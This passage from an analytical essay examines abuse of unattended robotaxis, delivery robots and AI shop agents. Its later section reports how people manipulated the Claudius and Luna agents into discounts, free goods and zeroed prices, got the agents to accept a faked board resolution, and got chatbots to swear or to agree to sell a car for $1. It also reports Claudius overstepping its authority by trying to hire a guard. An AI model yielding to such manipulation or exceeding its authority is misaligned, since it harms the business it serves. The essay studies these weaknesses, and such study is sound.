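The main objection to interpreting these attacks as political is that writers usually supply the motive afterward. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco burned an empty Waymo car. Many people in the city were already unhappy with robotaxis, but Future of Being Human's *Setting fire to self-driving cars won’t help build a better future* calls it "simply too convenient" to treat the fire as a public backlash against the technology. Some people in a crowd may hate robotaxis while others are drunk, excited or copying their friends. Nobody ever publicly identified hitchBOT's attacker, so there is no stated motive to check.

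Even when people explain themselves, their reasons can fit several of Cohen's categories. The wife of the Jeep driver in Chandler said that her husband found it "entertaining to brake hard" in front of the vans. The couple also said that a van had nearly hit their ten-year-old son, and complained that nobody had asked if they wanted to take part in the test. The husband's actions could therefore be classed as play, revenge or ideology. Randazzo thought that general unease about the technology, rather than mistakes by the cars, caused almost all the Chandler incidents, but this couple described both.

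The evidence is stronger when people state a grievance before they act. Safe Street Rebel did so, and an activist told Disconnect that the city had not consented to the trials. The video that made the political case also described coning as "really fun", so protest and play overlapped even in this case.

Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments sent to California's regulator about charging fares for driverless rides. Dangerous encounters with the cars and the lack of communication with them came up most often, in 76 sentences each. Privacy came up in 42, the lack of public involvement in 25, and lost jobs in 19. Because the counts depend on keywords, they can miss a lot. The method found no sentences about illegal driving, even though Nordhoff quotes people who complained of cars running stop signs.

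The comments to the regulator show that people had political grievances before the fires of 2024 and 2025, but not that the commenters, or anyone who agreed with them, lit those fires. The protesters in Los Angeles had a different stated cause, and people there also vandalised dumpsters and looted a shop (Fortune, 2025).

Whether the crowd spared other cars would be better evidence of its motive than an interpretation of the fires. If people singled out Waymo cars for what they represented, ordinary cars parked on the same streets should have survived much more often, whereas they should have fared about as badly if people wanted to burn anything large and unguarded. A robotaxi also has no driver to refuse to go near a riot or drive away once one begins, so more of them might burn even if nobody in the crowd cared that they were driverless.

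### Attacks per mile

No regulator, company or researcher seems to have published a rate of attacks per mile for robotaxis in 2025 or 2026. Mileage figures are available, but nobody has published a matching count of attacks. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, and The Verge Today (2026) reports that the fleet has about 3,000 vehicles and drives over 4 million miles a week.

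Waymo publishes detailed crash rates per million miles, including for crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The institute still considered the federal data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Even a better crash-reporting system could miss most of the behaviour discussed here, because slashing a tyre or putting a cone on the bonnet is not a crash.

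At Chandler's rate of 1.2 attacks per million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would be attacked about five times a week, or 250 times a year. Headlines would report a surge in violence compared with the 21 cases in Chandler, even though the risk per mile would be the same.

A rate would also need a clear unit. The Los Angeles fires count as at least five attacks if the unit is a damaged car, but as one if the unit is a hostile crowd. Five cars burned on the same occasion are much weaker evidence of everyday risk than five burned in different months, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty.

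### Why before and after won't do

Companies removed safety operators from robotaxis while expanding into new places. Any difference in attacks between the years with operators and the years without them could therefore be due to the change in location alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people attack automated cars once per million miles in a suburb and five times per million downtown, whether or not an operator is on board. While operators are still in the cars, the company drives 90% of its miles in the suburb, and the overall rate is 1.4 attacks per million miles. After removing them, it drives 80% of its miles downtown, and the rate rises to 4.2. The rate triples because more of the driving is downtown, not because the operators are gone.

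Politics changed as well. The coning campaign came just before a vote on expansion, and people burned robotaxis in Los Angeles during protests over immigration. The cars were also becoming more familiar, which should have reduced playful testing. These changes could move the rate of attacks in different directions, so a flat rate would be no more informative than a rising one.

Removing the operator also changes how a company finds out about attacks. An operator who hears a rock hit the van calls dispatch. With nobody on board, staff have to notice the damage later or find the attack in the camera footage. The recorded rate could therefore fall just because nobody is there to report minor incidents. A company can also lower its later rate, without changing anyone's behaviour, by avoiding streets where residents are hostile, as Waymo apparently preferred to do in Chandler.

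An operator could make a better comparison with cars already in service, because a robotaxi carries passengers for part of every day and is empty for the rest. It could use its records to compare attacks per mile with and without passengers, on the same streets and at the same hours, which would remove most of the differences between cities and years. Occupied and empty cars would still differ, because empty cars spend more time parked and passengers often travel between busy places. The operator would therefore need to count stationary time separately.

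The fleet is probably large enough to detect a difference between occupied and empty cars. If the cars drove half their miles empty and people attacked empty cars twice as often per mile, about 70 independent attacks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the Chandler rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would record that many in about 15 weeks. The comparison would show how much a passenger protects a car. To measure the effect of a safety operator, the company would have to put operators back into a random selection of cars for a few months, which would be expensive. The operators would also have to log every incident in the same way as the staff who review footage from the empty cars.

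## Discouraging abuse when nobody is there

Putting a safety operator back into every robotaxi might prevent some attacks, but it would remove much of the reason for automating the car. Companies can instead try to replace some of what a person in the car does. A driver can retaliate when someone cuts in, appeal to onlookers, tell an attacker to stop, and describe the attacker to the police. Machines and remote staff can do a version of each, though some work much better than others.

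### Retaliation by the machine

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested whether a self-driving car could discourage people from pushing in by making them wait the next time. Participants in the United States played an online game in which they drove towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other end. Whichever car started closer had the right of way, and each participant started closer in half of the 20 rounds. Each round paid 13 cents, minus 1 cent for every two seconds the participant took to cross, so participants could earn more by ignoring the rule and driving onto the bridge first.

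For the 18 people in the control group, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. For the other 37, it also backed off, but retaliated in the next round by driving onto the bridge first and crossing very slowly. After a round without bullying, it went back to following the rules.

The researchers calculated how slowly the car should cross using an idea named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other then makes the best of it. If π is the car's strategy, M(π) is the driver's best response, and *V* is what each can expect to earn, the car chooses π to

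maximise *V*car(π, M(π)), subject to *V*driver(π, M(π)) ≤ θ.

The car does as well as it can while keeping the driver's earnings at or below θ. Without that limit, it would do best by always taking the bridge first, which would make it the bully. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge indefinitely, but then the car would never get across either. Cooper and colleagues set θ at 2 cents, which meant blocking the driver for about 18 seconds.

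Eight of the 55 participants never bullied the car. All 16 people in the control group who bullied it did so more than once, while 14 of the 31 in the punishment group who tried it stopped after one attempt. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. Only 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car's was. Most of them therefore knew they were behaving badly, which fits the lost-threat explanation.

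The slow crossing may not fully explain the effect. The punishing car also sounded its horn while someone was bullying it and throughout the next round, and the researchers did not test the horn and the delay separately. They had noticed that people did not understand why the car behaved as it did without the horn. But in the survey afterwards, participants mostly attributed their change of heart to the delay.

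A real car could do little of this safely. In the game, the same driver met the same car 20 times in a row, whereas the next person a robotaxi meets is nearly always a stranger who has done nothing wrong. Judging by the payoffs, going first earned the driver about 2 cents more than waiting for a car that crossed promptly, and a punished round cost the driver about 8 cents. Bullying would therefore still have paid for a driver who expected punishment less than a quarter of the time. To punish people that often on the street, a fleet would have to recognise them from one car to the next, by their faces or number plates.

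Blocking a road also punishes the robotaxi's passengers and everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance. The players could not get hurt or get out of their cars, but a real driver who got angry might overtake dangerously or ram the robotaxi. The car might also retaliate against someone who had gone first by mistake. Onlookers may not take the car's side either, because people who watched film clips of abuse judged robots that fought back more harshly than humans who did. A company can probably safely borrow only two things from the experiment: using the horn, which Camara and Fox also suggested as a mild penalty, and backing off less readily when the road is clear.

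### Getting bystanders to step in

Even when no staff are nearby, a machine often has other people around it. The robot in the Osaka shopping centre made use of them by moving towards adults. Other researchers have studied whether a robot can get onlookers to defend it.

In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018), 48 people in the United States learned Braille letters on a tablet, each with a partner secretly working for the researchers. A small toy robot called Cozmo sat behind the tablet. Whenever the partner got certain answers wrong, he insulted the robot, and later he shook it and knocked it over. The experimenter had left the room so that her authority would not affect what people did.

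Nobody told the man outright to stop. Just over half made a discouraging remark, such as asking why he was angry. Of the 48 people, 45 set the robot upright again, but seven of them waited until the man had gone to fetch the experimenter. Some felt sorry for the robot, while others wanted to get on with the task, liked things tidy or did not want the blame for a broken robot. People who said they had not intervened often thought it was not their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object.

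One participant held back from intervening because "someone else would be watching". A single answer is weak evidence, but it suggests a possible drawback of advertising remote supervision. A notice on a delivery robot that staff are monitoring it might deter an attacker but also lead onlookers to leave the problem to the staff.

The robot ignored the abuse, shut down for 15 seconds, or reacted with sadness and then anger. These reactions did not reliably change how many people intervened, but so many people set the robot upright that there was little room for an increase. People felt more distressed when the robot shut down than when it showed emotion (5.7 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale). Five people found its angry noises annoying. Tan and colleagues suggest that a robot that gets angry may also look as if it can defend itself.

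Vázquez and other researchers at Yale University then added companion robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes the experiment, in which a participant built structures out of wooden blocks with three Cozmo robots and an undercover researcher. One robot kept making mistakes, and the researcher called it stupid, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time it was mistreated, the robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. For some participants the other two robots did nothing, and for others they turned towards the mistreated robot and looked sad too.

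Participants were more likely to step in when the other robots looked sad. But they did not report more empathy for the victim or see its treatment as more abusive, so pity does not obviously explain the difference. The Yale team suggests that people may have felt empathy without realising it, or that the sad robots made the researcher seem more like an outsider to the group. The unresponsive robots may also have discouraged people from acting by making it seem normal to ignore the abuse.

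In the experiment, the undercover researcher also remarked that the robots "looked sad for him", and hearing a person say this could have caused some of the effect. Repeating the experiment without any mention of the robots' feelings would test that. The Yale team counted fairly gentle acts as interventions, such as checking on the robot afterwards or telling it "It's OK yellow", and these would not stop an attack.

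In both experiments the abuser followed a script, so neither could measure how often a bystander's objection ends the abuse. He was also no threat to the participants, yet five people in the Yale experiment said they had felt too shy, scared or uncomfortable to confront him. A drunk stranger kicking a robot at night would be much more intimidating.

Onlookers may also care less about other machines than about a small toy with a face. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), witnesses reported less anger and guilt over the abuse of a spider-shaped robot than over that of more humanlike ones. In *Can Robots Be Bullied?* (Sanoubari, Young and colleagues, 2021), people were less willing to step in for a bullied robot than for a bullied person.

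Delivery robots usually travel alone, so they have no companions to look sad when someone mistreats them. A robot could still look sad and stop for a few seconds, as Vázquez recommends, but this wouldn't help a robotaxi, because activists in San Francisco put cones on cars to make them stop, and a car that shuts down during an attack strands its passengers. A crowd may also side with the attacker, as one did when a man trapped three passengers in January 2026. Mistakes by the machine make this more likely. In a trial run at Yale, the robot destroyed something the participant had helped to build, and the participant then joined in the mistreatment. Similarly, people held up by a robotaxi that has just blocked a fire engine are unlikely to help it.

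### Alarms and voices

Starship's delivery robots sound an alarm when someone picks them up, and remote staff can talk to people nearby through a loudspeaker. The company does not seem to have published a comparison of theft or damage with and without the alarm. An alarm might startle a thief or bring people to the window, but neighbours may learn to ignore it, as they quickly do with a sensitive car alarm.

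Delivery robots are especially prone to false alarms because many people lift or push them to help. Suppose, using invented figures, that passers-by lift robots 20 times to free them from snow or kerbs for every time someone lifts one to steal it. More than 95% of these alarms would then be set off by people trying to help, who might not help again. Remote staff could reduce false alarms by turning off the alarm when a robot signals that it is stuck.

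A recorded voice can encourage more abuse. For *Too good to be true* (2024), researchers had either a person or Nao, a small humanoid robot, offer people free cookies. Nobody stole from the person, but 21 people stole from the robot. Nine people touched the robot uninvited, and eight of them repeatedly pressed its power button. Nao told people who touched it, "Do not touch me," and told those who stole that they needed its permission. Two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more until the experimenters came over and told them to stop.

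Replacing the person with a robot changed several things at once, including who would be offended by a theft and how interesting the cookie stand was. Nobody stole money, so people may have thought a cookie was acceptable to take. The failure of the warning is more informative. The robot's protest seems to have become part of the entertainment, as the robot's reactions did for the children in Osaka, while an instruction from a person ended it.

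A remote operator's voice conveys more human presence than the robot's recording but less than an experimenter in the room. The Zurich coin-tossing results suggest that a voice alone can restrain people, provided they know it is live. An operator could make that clear by mentioning the colour of somebody's jacket.

In 2006, Middlesbrough, in north-east England, tried something similar by fitting loudspeakers to some of its street cameras so that operators could tell people to pick up their litter. The government later paid for other areas to copy the idea. There seems to be no controlled evaluation of how much the voice added to the effect of the cameras. Delivery companies could easily run one by having staff speak up in a random half of the cases where someone blocks or climbs on a robot, and recording how long the interference lasts. Staff would have to notice the interference in time,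 which is harder when robots mostly drive without anyone watching.

### Cameras and pictures of eyes

Robotaxis and many delivery robots already carry cameras, so making people aware of those cameras may be the cheapest substitute for a witness. Closed-circuit television (CCTV) has been studied extensively, though mainly with fixed cameras. Brandon Welsh and David Farrington reviewed the evidence in 2009 and updated their review in 2019 with Eric Piza and Amanda Thomas. Other reviews have examined whether just a picture of eyes makes people more generous (Stephanie Northover and colleagues, 2017) or less antisocial (Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox, 2019).

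| Review | What it pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh and Farrington, 2009 | 41 evaluations of CCTV | 16% less crime; 51% less in car parks |
| Piza and colleagues, 2019 | 76 evaluations of CCTV | 13% less crime; 37% less in car parks; no reliable effect on violent crime |
| Northover and colleagues, 2017 | 26 experiments with eyes on how much people gave, 27 on whether they gave at all | No reliable effect on either |
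| Dear and colleagues, 2019 | 15 experiments with eyes on antisocial behaviour | 35% lower risk |

The CCTV percentages are relative to similar places without cameras. If crime fell from 100 offences to 80 where the cameras were and from 100 to 92 elsewhere, the reduction attributed to the cameras would be 13% (1 − 80/92), not 20%. This correction only works if crime would otherwise have changed by the same proportion in both places. Authorities tend to install cameras after an unusually bad spell, when crime would probably have fallen anyway. Cameras can also reveal offences that nobody would have reported, which makes them look less effective than they are.

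Cameras worked better when somebody monitored them and when they came with other measures, such as better lighting or security guards. Part of their effect may therefore depend on the people watching. In a car park, most crime is against vehicles, and a thief has time to think about the risk. A parked robotaxi is a similar target. Someone who punches a car in a rage is more like the violent offenders whom cameras did not reliably deter. An attacker can also break the camera along with the car.

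Robotaxis need their cameras to drive, so nobody can compare abuse before and after the cameras are installed. A company could test whether reminding people about the cameras reduces abuse by putting a prominent "recording" light or notice on a random half of its vehicles. As with the dummy cameras on buses in north-east England, people's belief that they are being recorded may matter as much as the recording itself.

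The reviews of pictures of eyes measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Eyes may stop people littering or stealing without making them generous. Dear and colleagues expected this difference because people are especially sensitive to threats. They also compared their 35% for eyes favourably with the 16% for CCTV. This comparison unfairly favours eyes, because many of the experiments with them measured minor misconduct over a short time, whereas the CCTV evaluations counted crimes across whole districts, often for a year or more. Small experiments are also more likely to be published when they find an effect.

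In a field study, Daniel Nettle, Kenneth Nott and Melissa Bateson put signs at three places on a British university campus where thieves often took bicycles. The signs showed a pair of staring eyes and the words "Cycle thieves, we are watching you". Over the following year, thefts fell from 39 to 15 at those places but rose from 31 to 51 elsewhere on campus, so the total fell only from 70 to 66. The thieves seem to have moved to places without signs, and the words may have influenced them as much as the eyes.

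If a delivery company put eyes on all its robots, people might attack rental scooters or another company's robots instead. The research used images of human eyes, often with a stern expression, while robot makers prefer friendly cartoon eyes, which don't look like surveillance.

### When the police get involved

A camera that records an offence deters people only if they face consequences afterwards, and in Denver there have been few. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* describes a man whom police suspect of around 30 egg attacks on Waymo cars since the company began offering rides there in September 2026. Police say he blocked the cars with his Toyota and traffic cones and then threw eggs, sometimes without getting out.

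The man has repeatedly attacked cars covered in cameras. Police have photographs and video of him and know which car he drove, but the car belongs to a company that leases to ride-hailing drivers, and he was still unidentified in late November. Waymo provided the figure of 30 attacks, and its investigator reported seven of them to the police, according to a newspaper report reposted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

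Even identifying the attacker might not lead to a conviction. A spokesman for the district attorney said the office did not believe a crime had occurred, because the eggs caused no damage. Waymo replied that it had taken cars out of service and paid about $2,000 for cleaning. If that bill covers all 30 attacks, cleaning cost about $67 per attack. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that prosecutors are still collecting evidence of possible damage and plan to work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop him.

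The chance of punishment is the chance that someone records the act, times the chance that the police identify the offender, times the chance that a court punishes them. Suppose, using invented figures, that cameras record every attack, police identify half the attackers, and courts punish a tenth of those. Only 5% of attacks would lead to punishment. Better cameras could at most double that by helping the police identify every attacker, and they would not lead to any punishment for egging a car if that is not a crime.

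A human driver might have changed the legal position as well as the man's behaviour. Boxing in a driver and pelting the car can frighten or confine them, which would give prosecutors other offences to consider. With nobody inside, there was no human victim for the man to face or for prosecutors to cite, so they had to look for damage to property. The man's motive is unknown. His car came from a company that supplies Lyft drivers, so Tangermann suggests that he may resent driverless taxis, but anyone might lease such a car.

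The police were quicker in Los Angeles. At about 1:35 pm on a Saturday in July 2026, somebody reported a man on top of a driverless car in East Hollywood, vandalising its windscreen. According to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026), a bystander's video showed him pulling devices off the roof. Officers arrested him on suspicion of vandalism.

The people nearby apparently did not stop the attack, but someone called the police and someone, possibly the same person, recorded it. They did part of a guardian's job, and the attacker was still there when the officers arrived. If the same attack had happened on an empty street at 3 am, Waymo might have had good footage of someone it could not identify. Even a machine built for surveillance has needed the police to deal with an attacker. In 2017, police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man accused of hitting a Knightscope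 security robot (Reisinger, 2017).

### Arresting a protester

On 14 October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania, was leaving a flu-shot appointment in Philadelphia when she saw an Uber Eats robot and stood in front of it. She had been blocking the robots for months. PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reports that she was protesting companies that replace human delivery workers to increase their profits.

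Police had received a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot". Officers repeatedly asked Marvin to let the robot finish its delivery, and arrested her when she refused. Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026) says that Marvin, who used to teach a course on freedom of expression, received a notice for disorderly conduct and plans to challenge it under the First Amendment.

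Marvin damaged nothing, and prosecutors said the same of the man in Denver. He blocked cars and threw eggs at them, but only she faced a charge. The obvious difference is that she stayed and disobeyed the officers in front of her, while he drove away. A system that relies on officers finding someone at the scene will therefore catch open protesters more easily than people who attack and run.

Cameras are also unlikely to deter Marvin. She says her protests start interesting conversations with passers-by, so being seen is part of their purpose, and her arrest has brought her a much larger audience than blocking a delivery could have alone. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that she intends to do it again.

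American governments can usually stop protesters from blocking a pavement, whatever their message, because other people need to use it. Marvin says she leaves room for pedestrians. If so, she is blocking only a robot, not a person as she would be with a human courier, though she also delays the customer waiting for lunch and the company that owns the robot. Her supporters can argue that public debate justifies delaying a robot for a few minutes. The company can answer that a pavement is not open to its business if anyone may stop a lawful delivery indefinitely. The company's argument gets stronger as the delay gets longer, and Marvin told PhillyVoice that she had been there "quite a long time" before the officers approached.

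### What the cameras should keep

Footage that identifies a vandal can also identify a protester or someone who was walking past. In a hypothetical example, a robot makes ten deliveries a day, is vandalized once in every 1,000 deliveries, and films 300 passers-by a day. It would film about 30,000 passers-by for every act of vandalism. These figures are invented, but even if vandalism were ten times as common, the robot would still film about 3,000 passers-by for each act.

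Keeping all the video and searching it for faces would give a company the best chance of recognising a repeat offender. It would also let the company, or the police if they obtained the records, list everyone who had stood in front of a robot or attended a demonstration nearby. Such a system might deter people with a lawful complaint more than determined vandals, who could wear masks, as some of the activists who put cones on robotaxis did.

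A narrower approach would be to overwrite the machine's video after a few minutes unless a sensor detects that the machine has been hit, lifted or damaged. That would preserve footage of the man on the roof in East Hollywood, but not of someone who stands quietly in front of a delivery robot. It would miss some serious cases, such as a man who stops a robotaxi to harass the woman inside without touching the car. Passengers would therefore need a button to save the video, and remote staff would need to be able to save it when they see a threat.

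Companies that didn't keep images of faces would lose some evidence about people who repeatedly obstruct their machines, and repeated obstruction can cost more than a dent. They could still count the obstructions and record how long each lasted. If one person kept returning, staff could ask the police to come while the person was there, as officers did in Philadelphia, or talk to the person first, as Kiwibot's chief executive did with the teenagers in Berkeley.

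## AI agents that work unattended

Customers can mislead or insult an AI agent that runs a shop, or press it for money, though they can't physically attack it. In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests the safety of AI systems, had an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service, while Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge.

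### What customers asked for

Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but employees had much more success asking for discounts. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which many others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request for a cube had started a craze for them. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

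Arguing for a free cube exploits the shop in a way that accepting a mistaken price does not, and Anthropic did not publish how much money the shop lost to each. Some customers were helpful. One offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, although they may have been testing whether Claudius would recognise a bargain. Another asked why Claudius gave employees a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were employees. Claudius announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

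Fear of getting caught cannot have had much effect on the customers, because they were using their employer's messaging service and the company could find out who had asked for what. But their employer had set up the agent as an experiment, and finding its weaknesses was useful, so they had something close to permission, like the people who could earn $100 for kicking a delivery robot. Anthropic did not run a comparison shop with a human shopkeeper, so nobody knows how hard the same people would have haggled with a person.

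### Adding controls

For the next phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, a customer database and a constant view of what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering, and they instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still had to go through a human to pay a supplier. They also gave it a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), says that weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

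After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and turned down more than 100.

Cutting discounts doesn't necessarily reduce losses. A hypothetical shop that gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 in a month loses $300 on them. If the number of discounts falls by 80% and the number of refunds triples, the total rises to $340. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money despite Seymour.

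Seymour was a poor check partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. If two checks each miss 10% of bad requests for unrelated reasons, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% do. The human check on purchases was more independent, but it covered payments to suppliers, whereas customers gained mainly through prices, refunds and credits.

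Anthropic considers the requirement to follow procedures one of the most effective changes. But the models improved during the same period, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much was due to better controls and how much to less demanding customers. Many employees had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and others persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. Since the emoji earned them nothing, their motive seems much more like curiosity than greed.

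Other customers sometimes acted as guardians. When an engineer proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. Another colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was illegally low. In a private chat with an agent, nobody else would have been there to object.

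The reported shoplifting is the closest thing to ordinary crime in either phase. The only evidence for it is one person's account, and someone could have stolen just as easily from an unattended fridge with an honesty box and no AI.

### A newsroom and a shop on Union Street

When employees' attempts to trick the agent slowed down, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try. Within three weeks the newsroom's machine had lost more than $1,000 and given away nearly all its stock, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. Reporters got the agent to set every price to zero. They also faked a board resolution, which both Claudius and Seymour accepted.

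The newsroom trial fits the curiosity explanation, because attempts to trick the agent picked up again as soon as it met people who were new to it. But Anthropic had invited the reporters to attack the agent, and they would have a better story if the shop collapsed. So while the trial is good evidence of the agents' weaknesses in 2025, it is poor evidence of how often customers would look for them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same weakness in the company's other agents, which regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. Models have become much more capable since, so those results are a poor guide to what a current agent would give away.

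Andon Labs' AI-run businesses grew from a vending machine to stores and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An AI called Mona manages a café in Stockholm, where human baristas make the drinks. Euronews (2026) reports that many customers come to see how AI might change everyday jobs. In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop on Union Street, Andon Market. Customers there pick up a telephone to ask about an item or buy it.

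One customer went to the shop in April 2026 to test Luna's limits. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how he tried and failed to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to find out how the shop set its prices. A note about the reporter he was talking to then appeared on Luna's touchscreen, and he realised that Luna had been listening. Another customer got a free sweatshirt after asking for a discount in return for a YouTube video about the shop. According to RetailWire, Luna turned down an NBC News reporter who proposed a similar deal for a candle. A human manager might have made both decisions, since publicity can be worth the price of a sweatshirt.

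These customers got much less than the reporters in the newsroom, but Andon Market had a newer model, ordinary shoppers and a human clerk, and any of these could explain the difference. The clerk was visible but had little authority. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes SFGate's reporter, who found that a visitor had to buy a can of soda from Luna by telephone even with the clerk standing there. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Customers seem to have caused little of this loss, because hardly anyone was buying and the AI cost far more to run than the shop earned.

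### Insults and bargaining in customer service

*Real conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015) found that people also used more profanity with a chatbot than with each other. It compared 100 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that people use for fun, to 100 instant-messaging conversations between humans. People sent Cleverbot more messages, but shorter ones. Some of the difference must come from who starts such a conversation and why. A bored person who opens Cleverbot may want to see how it responds to an insult, while someone with a missing parcel wants help finding it.

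Customers with a real complaint can be abusive for a different reason. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues analysed chatbot sessions at an international telecoms company and ran four experiments. Making the chatbot more humanlike reduced satisfaction among customers who arrived angry, but not among the rest. Satisfaction is only a rough guide to abuse, but the result is a reason not to give a customer-service agent a face and a name in the hope that people will be kinder to it.

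Frustration can also turn into play. In January 2024, a customer who could not get help with a parcel from the delivery company DPD's chatbot got it to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. He posted the results online, and DPD switched off the AI part of the service. A month earlier, a visitor to a California car dealership's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet for a dollar. The visitor shared the conversation as a joke, and the dealership did not hand over the car. These cases don't show how common such attempts are, because people rarely post the ones that fail.

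People bargain differently when both sides expect to keep doing business. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in Canada in which a chatbot negotiated terms with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, saving Walmart an average of 1.5%. The suppliers were identifiable companies that wanted to keep selling to Walmart, and Walmart had decided in advance what the chatbot could concede, so a supplier had little to gain from tricking it. These were sellers and not shoppers, but the difference suggests that anonymity and one-off dealing encourage more trickery than software does by itself.

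Companies often tell customers that staff may read a chat or listen to a call. Neither phase of Project Vend tested whether such a notice changes what people write. The Zurich coin-tossing results suggest that it would have less effect than a live listener. A company could test the effect on its own customers by showing the notice to a random half of them and counting insults and false refund claims in each half. If the notice cut false claims from, say, 10% of all refund requests to 7.5%, the company would need about 2,000 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would also need to check claims equally thoroughly in both groups, because closer checking would uncover more false claims.

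### How far agents resemble robots

Customers of an AI-run shop, like people around an empty robotaxi, do not see anyone harmed by their actions. The loss falls on a company or an experiment's budget, and the cash games described earlier suggest that knowing this does little to restrain people.

Penalties also seem unlikely in both cases. A vandal may escape because nobody can identify him. A customer is usually identifiable from an account, a card number and a delivery address, but can claim to have been joking or to have believed the discount was genuine. Much of what Anthropic's employees did was not clearly wrong, since asking for a lower price is legal and a shopkeeper who agrees to it is responsible for that decision.

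Robotaxis and AI agents are most alike in how readily they give way. A robotaxi stops for anyone who steps in front of it, and Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad decisions came from its training to be helpful. But an agent that refuses a discount only disappoints someone, while a robotaxi that stopped giving way would kill people, so a company can reduce an agent's generosity much more than a car's caution. Andon Labs lost at most two sales through Luna's refusals over the hoodie and the candle.

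Against that, an attempt on an agent costs almost nothing. Carolyn Marvin had to stand on a Philadelphia pavement to block a delivery robot, and could block only one at a time. A customer can rephrase a request from bed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 1%, one attempt is hardly worth making, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success and 300 have a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that has refused a request in one form may well refuse it in another. But someone who finds wording that works can share it with thousands of strangers, and it may work on every copy of the agent until the company changes something. By contrast, someone who learns that a traffic cone stops a robotaxi still needs a cone and a robotaxi nearby to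 use that knowledge.

The customer may also be software. An agent sent to ask for a refund does not get bored or embarrassed, and the shopper who sent it may feel less responsible for what it claims. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report die rolls that determined their pay (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12–16% were honest when they could delegate the report to a machine by setting its goal somewhere between full accuracy and maximum profit. They never had to tell the machine to lie. Similarly, a shopper who would not type a false refund claim may let an agent make one.

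A visible person would therefore protect an AI-run shop less than a robotaxi. A clerk at the counter might embarrass a customer who is trying to trick the AI over the telephone, but can have no effect on a person in another city or on a program.

### Making agents harder to exploit

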